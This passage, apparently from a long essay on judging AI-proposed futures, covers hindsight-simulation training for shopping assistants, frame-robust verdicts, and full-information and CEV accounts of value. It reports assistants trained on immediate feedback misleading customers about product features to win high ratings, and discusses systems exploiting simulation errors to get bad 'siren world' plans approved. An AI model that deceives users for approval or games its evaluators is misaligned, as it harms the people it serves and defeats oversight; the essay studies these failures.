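Here *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the state of the world, and *EU(s, z)* is the value they can expect once they act. The only difference is that the foresight value uses the person's beliefs about the world, *b*, and the hindsight value uses the world model's estimate, *W*. The person's state of mind affects both values because it affects what they do. If an assistant convinces a customer that a television has an 8K screen, the customer buys it. The foresight value is then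 calculated as if the customer gets an 8K picture, and the hindsight value as if they get whatever screen the world model predicts the television has.

The method therefore works only if the advice does not affect the world model's beliefs. When a language model simulates the outcome, the designers can leave the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, the model might include an 8K screen in the outcome because of the assistant's claim about it, and the assistant would again benefit from making the claim.

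Liang and colleagues argue that the world model need not be very accurate, because the assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation that does not depend on what it says. But the assistant could still learn to exploit errors already in the simulation. If the world model always overrated a certain brand, the assistant would get good ratings by recommending that brand.

### The shopping experiments

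Liang and colleagues built the simulated shop to test this method. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, preferably at the lowest price. Only the assistant can see the full table of three options, which lists each option's price and eight other features, such as resolution and screen size for a television.

A customer who buys nothing gets a true utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required screen and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the other gives about 0.77.

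A larger language model played the customer, judged the service and simulated the outcome. In a separate check on ten cases, it preferred the same shop as most of the 30 people who judged each case. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, and the table gives the results for one of them.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
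|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Ordinary training left customers almost perfectly satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Satisfaction rose steadily during training as true utility fell. Hindsight made customers less satisfied but raised their utility above zero, even when a small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes. A different training method gave a similar result, with a utility of −0.51 without hindsight and 0.18 with it. Hindsight also helped when assistants recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

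Real people then used assistants trained each way. Each of the 200 participants saw one shopping problem, talked to one assistant and rated it before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
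| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants before they knew the outcome. They could ask good questions, including about the feature they needed and its price, but customers of the conventionally trained assistant still did worse on average than if they had left the shop. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how good their choices were, while the first ratings from customers of the assistant trained with hindsight did.

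The improvement may extend beyond shopping. On questions designed to catch invented facts, a model trained with hindsight only on shopping was right 50% of the time, versus 44% for the original model and 43% for the model trained on immediate feedback. However, the experiments used small models and imaginary purchases, and no independent team seems to have repeated them. Liang and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

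### From a purchase to a society

One sentence can report whether a television has an 8K screen, but a simulation of a whole society would contain billions of lives. Somebody has to summarise it or decide which parts to show, which brings back the selection of features that hindsight was supposed to avoid. If the program that writes the summary also learns from the evaluator's approval, it has the same incentives as the original describer.

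Showing the evaluator a random sample of lives would take this choice away from the describer, but the sample could easily miss a rare harm. If a harm affected one person in 1,000, it would affect eight million people in a world of eight billion, yet an evaluator who watched 100 randomly chosen lives would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to watch about 3,000 lives. At an hour per life and eight hours a day, watching them would take just over a year.

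Random sampling also works badly for harms that do not happen to anyone in particular. In the six-feature future, nobody can remove the people in charge, but this might never come up in an ordinary day at home or at work. An evaluator could watch thousands of these days and assume there were elections. Designers would have to decide whether to sample lives, days, laws or institutions, and a harm that is obvious in one kind of sample may not show up in another.

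The length of the simulation matters as well. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation gets longer, provided that each later step counts for less by a factor γ. After *N* steps, the part of the comparison between two courses of action that the evaluator has not seen is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r* is the value of a single step. For a television, the first few days tell the customer most of what they need to know. For a society, suppose each year counts for 1% less than the one before. A simulation of 50 years could then miss up to 60% of the largest possible difference between two futures, and it would take nearly 300 years to reduce this to 5%. If later generations count as much as earlier ones, the theorem gives no guarantee for a simulation of any length. Liang and colleagues themselves warn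 that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes that unfold in many stages.

Independence is also harder to achieve. In the shop, designers can hide the assistant's advice from the world model because the advice does not change the television. A world model for a society has to receive the plan, because the plan affects what happens, even if the model is never given the describer's account of it. A system that searched for plans whose simulations looked good could therefore still find siren worlds, by exploiting errors in the simulation or parts of it that the evaluator does not see.

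### Seeing only the option that was chosen

Liang and colleagues tested two amounts of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns whether the product they bought meets their requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they learn everything about all the options. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, and most of the results come from it, but it still allows an assistant to conceal some things.

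In one example, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options have them, at $950 and $770. A third costs $584, but the table does not specify its racks. An assistant trained on immediate feedback suggested that the $584 machine had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it and got the right racks, but paid $180 more than necessary. The simulated outcome would not have revealed the mistake, because the customer never learned about the other machines.

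Simulating only the future that an evaluator is about to approve would have the same weakness. They might see healthy, prosperous people and not know that another plan offered the same health and wealth with free elections. Oracle hindsight would reveal the better plan, but for whole societies it would mean showing the evaluator every feature of every alternative, which is more than anyone could take in. It might be more practical to simulate several plans and report the same features of each. This would expose a bad choice like the dishwasher, but only if the reported features included the one that mattered.

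A simulated society also needs simulated people. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) deals with the written summaries that researchers use to imitate users of AI systems. A summary can look reasonable but omit what is needed to reproduce how someone behaves. The proposed method has several simulators, built on different models, imitate the user from the summary, then uses the differences between these imitations and a real conversation to improve the summary. We have no real conversations from a future society to compare with. Running several simulators could still be useful, because their disagreements would show the evaluator where the forecast was unreliable, but simulators trained on similar data might all make the same mistake.

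Even a simulation that leaves out nothing important may not improve the verdict. *Augur* (2026) reports a test of a system, also called Augur, that simulates how invented people would react to a new product or policy. Four language models answered questions about 50 decisions, first from the title of each decision alone and then with a simulation added. The researchers decided in advance that an average gain of at least six percentage points would count as evidence that the simulation helped, and the result fell short of that. The simulation helped most when the title gave the model the least information. An evaluator of a distant future also starts out knowing very little, so they might gain more than those models did, but they would struggle to notice if the simulation was wrong.

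## Testing whether a verdict survives a change of description

Evaluators can't compare a forecast with a future that hasn't happened, but they can test how much their verdict depends on the description they read. Someone writes several true descriptions of one future, and evaluators judge each of them. Only a *frame-robust verdict* counts, meaning one that stays the same under every description in a stated set. The set has to be stated because few verdicts would stay the same under every possible true description. In the six-feature future, evaluators approve under ten of the 20 short descriptions and not under the other ten, so no verdict is robust across all 20.

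People remember versions they have already read, so testers would usually give each version to a different group, as in a split-sample poll. In the disease problem, the majority verdict is not robust, because it changes with the wording. If 75% of people had chosen the certain programme after one wording and 60% after the other, the majority verdict would have been robust, even though at least 15 people in 100 would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

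### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give a simple model of choices that depend on presentation. A choice problem is a pair (*A*, *f*), where *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of names on a ballot. The person's choice is *c*(*A*, *f*). An observer who sees the choices but not the frames learns only which options the person picks in at least one frame:

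$$C_c(A) = \{\,x : c(A, f) = x \text{ for some frame } f\,\}$$

Salant and Rubinstein warn that what looks like a frame can be relevant information. For example, a matchmaker who picks a different husband for each woman is not being inconsistent, because each match is a different outcome.

A description of a future could count as part of the future being judged or as a frame, which affects only the person judging. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest asking whether a condition would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car stays red when a planner picks it on the buyer's behalf, so its colour belongs to the car. The order of options on a form affects only the person filling it in, so it is a frame. By this standard the wording of a description is also a frame, because the people who live in the future will not experience the words that the evaluator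 read.

Leaving out a feature differs from rewording a description. Bernheim and Rangel treat the information a person has as part of what they are choosing between, so two descriptions with different facts present two different choices. If a verdict changes when the same facts are reworded, the evaluator's judgment of them is unstable, but if it changes when a fact is added, the evaluator didn't have enough information.

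Some frames also persist after the choice is made. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disagrees with both models, arguing that frames matter for people's welfare even though people do not control them when they choose. Suppose everyone in a future grows up calling its permanent rulers "the guardians" and feels safer as a result. The word is then part of life in that future, so an evaluator has a reason to take it into account.

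### Three futures under three descriptions

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that one option beats another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They write this as *x P\* y*:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X, d) \text{ for every } (X, d) \text{ in } G \text{ that offers both } x \text{ and } y$$

Here *X* is the set of options on offer, *d* is the frame, and *C*(*X*, *d*) contains the options the person is willing to choose. *G* is the set of choices that count as evidence of what is better for the person.

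Suppose an evaluator compares three futures, A, B and C, under three descriptions, and always picks the highest-ranked future on offer.

| Description | Ranking | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | A | B |
| Second | A, C, B | A | A | C |
| Third | B, A, C | B | A | B |

Only the preference for A over C survives. The evaluator can therefore drop C, but the rule does not settle the choice between A and B. If A turned out to be impossible, the rule would not settle the choice between B and C either.

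Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, however inconsistent the choices are. In one of their examples, a person picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, but picks *a* when all three are available. That last choice conflicts with picking *c* over *a*, so the rule leaves *a* and *c* undecided, which breaks the circle. The proof requires knowing what the person would choose from every finite set of options, so it isn't enough to ask about futures two at a time.

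They also prove that any rule that settles more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice, meaning that it ranks an option the person could have chosen above the one they did choose. Anyone who wants an answer about A and B must therefore be willing to set aside a choice the evaluator made.

The result depends heavily on which descriptions are in the set. Adding a description can only reduce the number of settled pairs, and a fourth description that led the evaluator to rank C first would remove the only result in the table. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it and picks the highest product. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 1, C wins when it has eleven advertisements and A has one. With no limit on advertising, every option wins in some frame, and an observer can learn nothing from the choices about what the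 person values. A describer could therefore protect a bad future from comparison by getting one sufficiently slanted description into the set.

The rule can leave a pair undecided even when the evaluator has a clear preference. In another example, a person notices options in a fixed order and considers only the first few. The rule then ranks one option above another only if the person both prefers it and notices it earlier. An evaluator who clearly prefers B but always notices A first would have no robust verdict.

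A verdict can also be robust but wrong, since every description of a siren world could win approval if none mentioned what was hidden in it. Salant and Rubinstein are themselves reluctant to treat people's choices as a guide to their well-being, and consider the link a strong assumption.

### What to do with undecided pairs

Sometimes checking only the most extreme frames is enough. Bernheim and Rangel consider a person who is consistent except that an irrelevant number they have just seen changes how much weight they give one good. If this person prefers one option to another at both the highest and the lowest weight, they prefer it in every such frame.

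The same method works for the six-feature future if wording affects only how the evaluator scores self-government. The other five features add up to +6. The evaluator scores "a permanent council governs" at −5 and "nobody can ever vote the rulers out" at −8, so the total is +1 with the first wording and −2 with the second, and the verdict is not robust. If the future had one more good feature worth +3, the totals would be +4 and +1, and approval would be robust across every wording scored between those two.

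Bernheim and Rangel object to following the majority of descriptions when the extremes disagree, because anyone can add more descriptions. A beats B in two of the three rows, so the majority favors A. If someone added two lightly reworded versions of the third description, B would win three to two. A rare description may also be the best one for making a good decision, for instance if it is the only one in which people understand the information.

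Asking the evaluator which description they trust most doesn't solve the problem. That question asks them to make another choice and needs its own wording, and their answer could conflict with their answer to a further question about which answers to trust. Bernheim and Rangel see no natural point at which to stop asking such questions.

They prefer to discard choices that people made without taking in the available facts. Suppose a person chooses one option after hearing a description and another after getting part of it in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person wants. Similarly, when American visitors to London look only to the left and step in front of a car, their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit.

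For futures, this could be a short comprehension test. If people who read the third description wrongly believed that B had free elections, their verdicts would not count, and A would then beat both B and C. The testers would have to write the questions before seeing any verdicts and apply them equally to approvals and rejections, so that they could not discard verdicts just because they disliked them.

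Some pairs will remain undecided, and people still need a policy for them. They could approve a future only if it robustly beat the present, which makes sense when a plan is irreversible and can wait. But then a single slanted description could block a very good future, and waiting could do harm if the present is getting worse. They could instead choose by lot among the futures that nothing robustly beats, but then a slanted description could give a bad future a chance of being picked.

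### Choosing features at random

Rewording leaves the describer free to choose the features. A random draw would take that choice away. Suppose a description shows *n* features out of *N*, and call the set drawn *S*. If *wᵢ* is the evaluator's score for feature *i*, they can estimate the total by scaling up what they see:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{N}{n} \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

For three features out of six, this means doubling the sum. The sums for all 20 descriptions of the six-feature future average 0.5, which doubles to +1, the true total. But a single description is nearly useless, because the doubled sums range from +24 to −22. The table shows the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average estimate and the true total, for different numbers of independent draws.

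| Random descriptions | Standard error | Chance of a wrong verdict (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 455 | 0.5 | 2% |

Reading 455 descriptions to judge six features is wasteful, because most of the effort goes into rereading the same facts. Far fewer descriptions are enough when the future is clearly good. For example, if the three bad features were worth only −1 each, the average of three random descriptions would fall below zero less than 1% of the time.

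It would be better to divide the features among evaluators. One evaluator scores three of the six, another scores the other three, and their scores add up to exactly +1 if they share the same values. Ten evaluators could cover 100 features by scoring ten each. Each person could take in everything they had to read, but wouldn't see the future as a whole.

That is a serious problem when features interact. Suppose long life is worth +4 when people can remove their rulers, but only +2 when they can't. The true total for the six-feature future is then −1, so the evaluator should reject it. But long life and the lack of self-government appear together in only four of the 20 descriptions. The average score across the 20 is 0.1, which doubles to +0.2, so the evaluator approves. More random descriptions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict. A statistician could correct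 the estimate by giving the interaction extra weight, but only if they already knew that these two features interact.

Random selection also handles rare disasters badly. Suppose a future has 99 features worth +1 each and one worth −200, such as an engineered disease that will eventually make everyone infertile. The total is −101. If each description shows ten random features, 90% of descriptions omit the disease and make the future look entirely good. Averaging enough descriptions would still give −101, but there is a 35% chance that ten descriptions would all omit the disease. If each evaluator read one description and then voted, about 90% would approve.

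A random draw prevents the describer from slanting the selection, but whoever writes the list of features still has plenty of influence. If the list for the six-feature future leaves out self-government, the total from random draws will settle at +6. If it includes both "machines record every conversation" and "no conversation is private", the loss of privacy counts twice and the total falls to −3. The describer could make important features more likely to be drawn, but somebody would have to decide which features are important.

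### Descriptions with a fixed format

People could also agree on a list in advance and use all of it every time. Health economists do this with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which describes a person's health under five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each heading, giving 3,125 possible health states. Members of the public value some of these states, often by deciding how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is eight years, the state is worth 0.8.

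Under this system, a company selling a painkiller can't describe patients only by their pain, because the description must also cover the other four headings. Similarly, a standard form for futures might always report on health, income, privacy, self-government and other topics, in the same words and order. This would restrict the describer more than a rule against lying would.

But people still react to a fixed format. Mulhern and colleagues (2016) presented the EQ-5D headings in three different orders and found that the weight people gave each heading differed between orders, though without a clear pattern. Rowen and colleagues (2012) found that adding the word "cancer" to an otherwise identical description could lower the value people gave to severe states of health. Using the same order and labels for every option treats the options alike, but it may still favour some of them. If people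 give extra weight to whatever comes first, a form that begins with health will consistently favour healthy societies over free ones.

The choice of headings matters even more. EQ-5D has no heading for sight or hearing, though researchers have experimented with adding them. A standard form for futures would probably have larger gaps, because people have much less experience of future societies than of illness. The form would also give an AI system a fixed set of features to maximise at the expense of everything else.

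Formats can be defined more precisely when the choice is about risks or delays. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, formally define a "transparent frame" for such choices, prove that it is unique, and give algorithms for constructing it. An experiment confirmed most of their predictions about how choices under risk shift between formats. Requiring the transparent frame could stop a describer from choosing the most flattering layout for a set of gambles. But the frame can be constructed only once the outcomes are given, and with futures the hard part is deciding which outcomes to report.

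Environmental economists have faced a more similar problem. They ask people how much they would pay for goods that nobody sells, such as the prevention of an oil spill, so the answers depend on a written description of a hypothetical situation. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. In its 1993 report, the panel recommended describing the proposed programme accurately, reminding people of their budgets and of alternative goods, and testing the effect of photographs beforehand, since a striking picture can sway people.

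Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) offer fuller guidelines in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, drawing on two decades of later research. They separate practices with enough evidence to recommend from those that remain uncertain. The guidelines probably make descriptions clearer and harder to slant, but two surveys could follow all of them equally well and still get different answers.

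The NOAA panel also wanted people's answers to vary with the size of the benefit. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Many later surveys have found that people say they will pay more for a larger benefit, though critics argue that the increase is often too small.

Anyone testing evaluators of futures should borrow this requirement and change the facts as well as the wording. An evaluator who approved every future, or who stopped reading after the first line, would give the same verdict however the description was reworded. If an evaluator gives the same answer whether or not people can remove their rulers, the stability of their verdict under rewording means very little.

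### Paraphrases written by AI

A language model can write hundreds of versions of a description in minutes, which makes large-scale tests of wording practical. Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, automatically paraphrased the questions in six standard tests and gave them to 34 language models. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. If verdicts on futures behave similarly, a preference for one future over another may survive rewording better than a judgment that a future is good enough. Those tests had correct answers, though, so verdicts on futures may be less stable.

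AI judges can change sides on moral questions too. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, whichever way the question was put. A model might therefore answer "no" to both "Should I act?" and "Should I hold back?", giving opposite advice on the same dilemma. The people in the study did not show this bias.

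Passing a paraphrase test is weaker evidence than the number of paraphrases suggests. Language models sometimes add or drop information when they rewrite a text, so somebody has to check that every version states the same facts. Paraphrases from one model may also share a pattern, such as listing good news first. And paraphrasing can't reveal facts that the original description left out. If the description says that most people live to 120 but not that they can't vote, every accurate paraphrase will leave that out too.

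Random paraphrases can also miss the wordings that matter. If 1% of acceptable wordings would reverse the verdict, 100 independent paraphrases would have a 37% chance of including none of them. Asking an AI critic to find a fair description that reverses the verdict would be more informative. If a capable critic failed after a long search, the verdict would be much more trustworthy. But people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as fair, because under the rule of unanimity a single unfair description could unsettle any verdict.

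### When a frame reveals a reason

All these tests treat dependence on wording as a fault to detect or average away. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that some framing effects are rational. His main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to get a wind for his fleet. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his men, but he would rather fail his men than murder his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

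If *o* is the outcome, *F*₁ and *F*₂ are two ways of framing it, and *A* is the alternative, Agamemnon's preferences are

$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o)$$

Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. In his view, people always choose between outcomes framed in some way, and in a complex situation each frame can bring out reasons that are almost invisible in the others. Someone who settled on one frame to keep their preferences consistent would ignore some of those reasons.

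The recording machines in the six-feature future could produce the same conflict. That future could be described as one where no kidnapper goes free for long, or as one where no teenager can confide in a friend without being recorded. An evaluator might prefer it to the present under the first description but prefer the present under the second. Averaging the two scores would give a number near zero, indistinguishable from the score for a future that nobody had strong feelings about.

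One reply is that the two descriptions mention different consequences, which the evaluator can list and weigh together. The conflict would then be an ordinary case of missing features. Bermúdez thinks that in the hardest cases no larger frame can combine the others, because the values involved cannot be measured on one scale. Critics answer that a person with conflicting values has incomplete preferences, and that a frame merely settles a choice that those preferences leave open. These critics still need to explain how people should reconcile their values, which the standard models of choice do not do.

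Others point out that people often don't choose their frames, which matters a great deal when an AI system writes the descriptions. Even if it is rational for Agamemnon to look at his decision in two ways, an evaluator who has seen only the frame a describer picked has not done that.

Bermúdez accepts that the classic experiments are different. People in those experiments usually don't notice that the two versions are equivalent, and they tend to revise their answers when someone points it out. This suggests that testers can sort the undecided cases by showing evaluators both descriptions, telling them that the future is the same, and asking again. If evaluators then give the same verdict for "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die", the earlier difference was probably a mistake, and the later verdict is the better guide.

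If the evaluator still wants the future when it is described as one in which no kidnapper escapes, and still rejects it when it is described as one in which a machine hears every secret, they have a genuine conflict of values. Testers should then report both reasons instead of averaging the two verdicts. The evaluator has to decide which reason matters more, because the machines will either record everyone or not.

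## Whether a fully informed evaluator would settle the matter

An evaluator who has thought about both the kidnappers and the teenagers, and still approves the future, could be mistaken in the sense that their verdict differs from the correct one. If a future can be good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it, the correct verdict is the one that matches this fact. But philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, and there is no agreed way to check a verdict against them. A popular alternative is to compare the evaluator's verdict with the one they would give if they knew everything relevant.

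By this standard, a description would be neutral if it led the evaluator to the verdict they would give with full information. The six-feature future totals +1, so a fully informed evaluator would approve of it, and ten of the 20 short descriptions would count as neutral. The definition works only if the fully informed evaluator would give a single verdict.

### What people would want if they knew everything

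*Full-information accounts* base a person's good on what they would want if they were fully informed. This avoids a problem with the simplest desire-based view, which says that whatever a person wants is good for them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives an obvious counterexample to that view, a person who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.

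The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded every other influence, including a therapist's prestige, rewards and evaluative language. His test therefore rules out loaded wording. But Brandt accepted that a desire learned early enough to resist all the facts counts as rational. Sennett objects that this would include the craving of an alcoholic who knows that drink has cost him his family, his job and his friends. An evaluator's childhood disgust at some harmless custom would pass the same test.

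In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what he would *want himself to want* if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The wording matters because an informed self may want things for himself that would not benefit the actual person. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That informed self would want hard problems for himself, but he could see that they would do the labourer little good.

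Murphy (1999) notes that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. The difference matters greatly for a distant future, about which hardly any facts are established. Brandt's evaluator might know little more about it than a real one, while Railton's would know everything, including whatever is hidden in a siren world.

Both accounts concern what is good for one person, whereas a verdict on a future affects everyone in it. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity in a proposed goal for a powerful AI system, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a system meant to help Fred would give him box B. CEV, a kind of indirect normativity, goes much further than correcting one belief. The system would predict what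 people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

CEV has a system predict what people would wish if they knew far more than a description could tell them, which seems to make descriptions unnecessary. But Yudkowsky saw that a person's extrapolated wishes might conflict with each other, vary greatly with small changes in the prediction, or be so remote from their present wishes that nobody could explain them to that person. The system would also have to decide how the people in its predictions learn what they know, and critics of full-information accounts argue that this decision can change what those people want.

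### The same facts in different forms

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, and Loeb (1995) argue that full information does not single out one set of desires. Their argument has four premises:

1. Something is good for a person if they would want it when fully and vividly informed.
2. People can represent the same facts in different ways.
3. What a person wants depends partly on how they represent the facts.
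4. Full information does not require one of these representations over the others.

If all four are true, full information can leave it open what the person would want, and therefore what is good for them.

The third premise has experimental support, since people valued the same state of health differently depending on whether they read about it as a list or as a narrative. This effect could decide the verdict on the six-feature future. Suppose two copies of the evaluator know every fact about the recording machines. One mostly thinks of a table of crimes solved and scores the machines at −2. The other mostly thinks of a girl lowering her voice in her own kitchen and scores them at −6. The future's total score is then +3 for the first copy and −1 for the second.

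A fully informed evaluator would arguably have both the table and the kitchen in mind, and so would probably avoid the simplest framing effects, such as the one in the disease problem. But full information doesn't settle how long to spend on each picture, or which to have in mind when deciding. Brandt asks for *repeated* thought about the facts, and an evaluator who thinks about the kitchen ten times as often as the table may well end up with a different desire from one who does the reverse.

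### Lives that no one person can compare

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the first place. Rosati calls the informed self the *Ideal Advisor*. The advisor has to compare the different lives a person might lead, and their argument is roughly this:

1. To compare two lives with full information, the advisor must know what each is like for the person living it.
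2. Knowing what some lives are like requires a particular character or history.
3. Some of these characters and histories exclude one another.

It follows that no single advisor could know what all the lives are like at once.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person cannot try all their possible first kisses to learn what each would be like, because after one they have already kissed somebody. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains her version of the argument by contrasting lives with flavours of ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream leaves a person with the same tastes as eating peach would. But someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensitivities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character left on which to base a preference.

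The advisor could try the lives one after another, but each would affect how they experienced the next. Suppose a simulated year in a society without recording machines doubles the evaluator's dislike of the machines, and a year among people used to them reduces that dislike by two points. The evaluator initially rates the machines at −4, and the other five features add up to +5.

| Order of the two years | Score for the machines | Total | Verdict |
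|---|---|---|---|
| Without the machines, then with them | −4, then −8, then −6 | −1 | Reject |
| With the machines, then without them | −4, then −2, then −4 | +1 | Approve |

An evaluator who lived for a year in each of two futures would have the same two experiences in either order, but the first could affect their judgment of the second. Forgetting the first year before the second begins would prevent this, but the evaluator would eventually have to remember both to compare them, and might judge them differently at different times.

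Shemmer accepts that the argument succeeds against the standard form of the theory. Norlin is less convinced, because he thinks Rosati shows only that an all-knowing advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests defining full information as everything the person is *capable* of knowing. That definition wouldn't require an impossible advisor, but the verdict would then depend on the limits of the evaluator's imagination. A person incapable of imagining life in a despised minority could approve a future that contained such a minority and still count as fully informed.

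Rosati also objects that, even if the advisor is possible, people may not care what their advisor wants. To understand how it hurts friends to hear their faults listed, the advisor needs empathy, and a person without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of someone who has it. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

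Shemmer adds that the advisor needs some goodwill towards the actual person, which information alone doesn't guarantee. The theory can't require the advisor to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and that is what the theory is meant to define. He also imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. An informed evaluator could come to approve of a society in the same way, and it would be hard to say why the actual evaluator should defer to that approval.

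### Many ways to improve a person

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a family of theories he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. In these theories, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. Full information is one kind of idealisation. Others give the person more empathy, remove their biases, or have thousands of copies of them argue and vote.

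Carlsmith shows how strange the result could be by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being recommends a universe of tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complicated patterns. The mirrors aren't conscious, and the closest comparison the being can offer is abstract jazz. It insists that Carlsmith would be making a terrible mistake if he created a world of happy puppies instead. Either it understands something precious that he can't, or the process of improvement has turned it into an alien, and he sees no obvious fact that decides which.

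Different procedures could lead to different versions of Carlsmith with different values, so he needs a way to choose between them. He considers three.

The evaluator could look for a procedure for idealising himself that the facts support. But if facts cannot determine what a person should value, they cannot determine how much weight he should give a simple principle over a strong intuition either. He could use whichever procedure he currently prefers, but his preferences might conflict, and he might be as wrong about procedures as about anything else. Or he could use the procedure his idealised self would choose, but this is circular, because he must first decide how to idealise himself. Nor is it enough for the idealised self to approve of how it came about, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing for making them care about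 paperclips.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, which is close to the problem of describing futures, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. If the idealisation procedure includes reading the novel, their idealised self is an egoist who thinks the book enlightened them; otherwise, it is an altruist who is glad to have avoided the book. A rule that the idealised self must know everything seems to require reading the novel, but reading it is an experience as well as a way to learn its contents.

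### Why idealise at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases value on desire should appeal to idealised desires, such as those a person would have if better informed. People replace a watch's weak battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, better information doesn't seem able to make those desires more accurate.

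Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that an evaluator can be right or wrong about what an option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Someone running a careful taste test has people clear their palates between flavours and changes the order of the samples. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win, because the aim is only to let people taste each one accurately.

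This also partly answers Velleman and Loeb. If two ways of representing the facts lead to different desires, the better one is whichever gives a truer impression of what the option would be like. A list that leaves a reader unmoved by severe pain does badly on this test, and so does a story about one rare accident that makes a whole society seem dangerous.

The test is less useful for judging a future than for choosing ice cream, because the person who tastes the ice cream is also the one who will eat it. The evaluator would need an accurate impression of life in that society for billions of people with different characters, and would then have to decide how much each of those lives counted. Even with an accurate impression of daily life, they might not know how bad it is that nobody can remove the rulers, if most people there never think about it. Sobel admits that an idealisation loses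 this justification if it can't provide a perfect forecast, and he leaves his own earlier problem of the first kiss unsolved.

### Several ideal selves

If a person has several equally good ideal selves, those selves could decide together. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating versions of a person that start from different times in their life and develop in different ways, then having some of them vote and trade in a parliament. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a 2016 proposal in which delegates representing billions of people negotiate and vote on what an AI system will do.

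Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, treats disagreement between idealised advisors as a problem for the theory of voting. For example, nine ideal selves might differ in how they rank three futures, one with very long lives, one with the most freedom and one with the kindest people. The voting rule used to combine their rankings can decide which future wins.

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
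|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Long lives | Kindness | Freedom |
| 3 | Freedom | Kindness | Long lives |
| 2 | Kindness | Freedom | Long lives |

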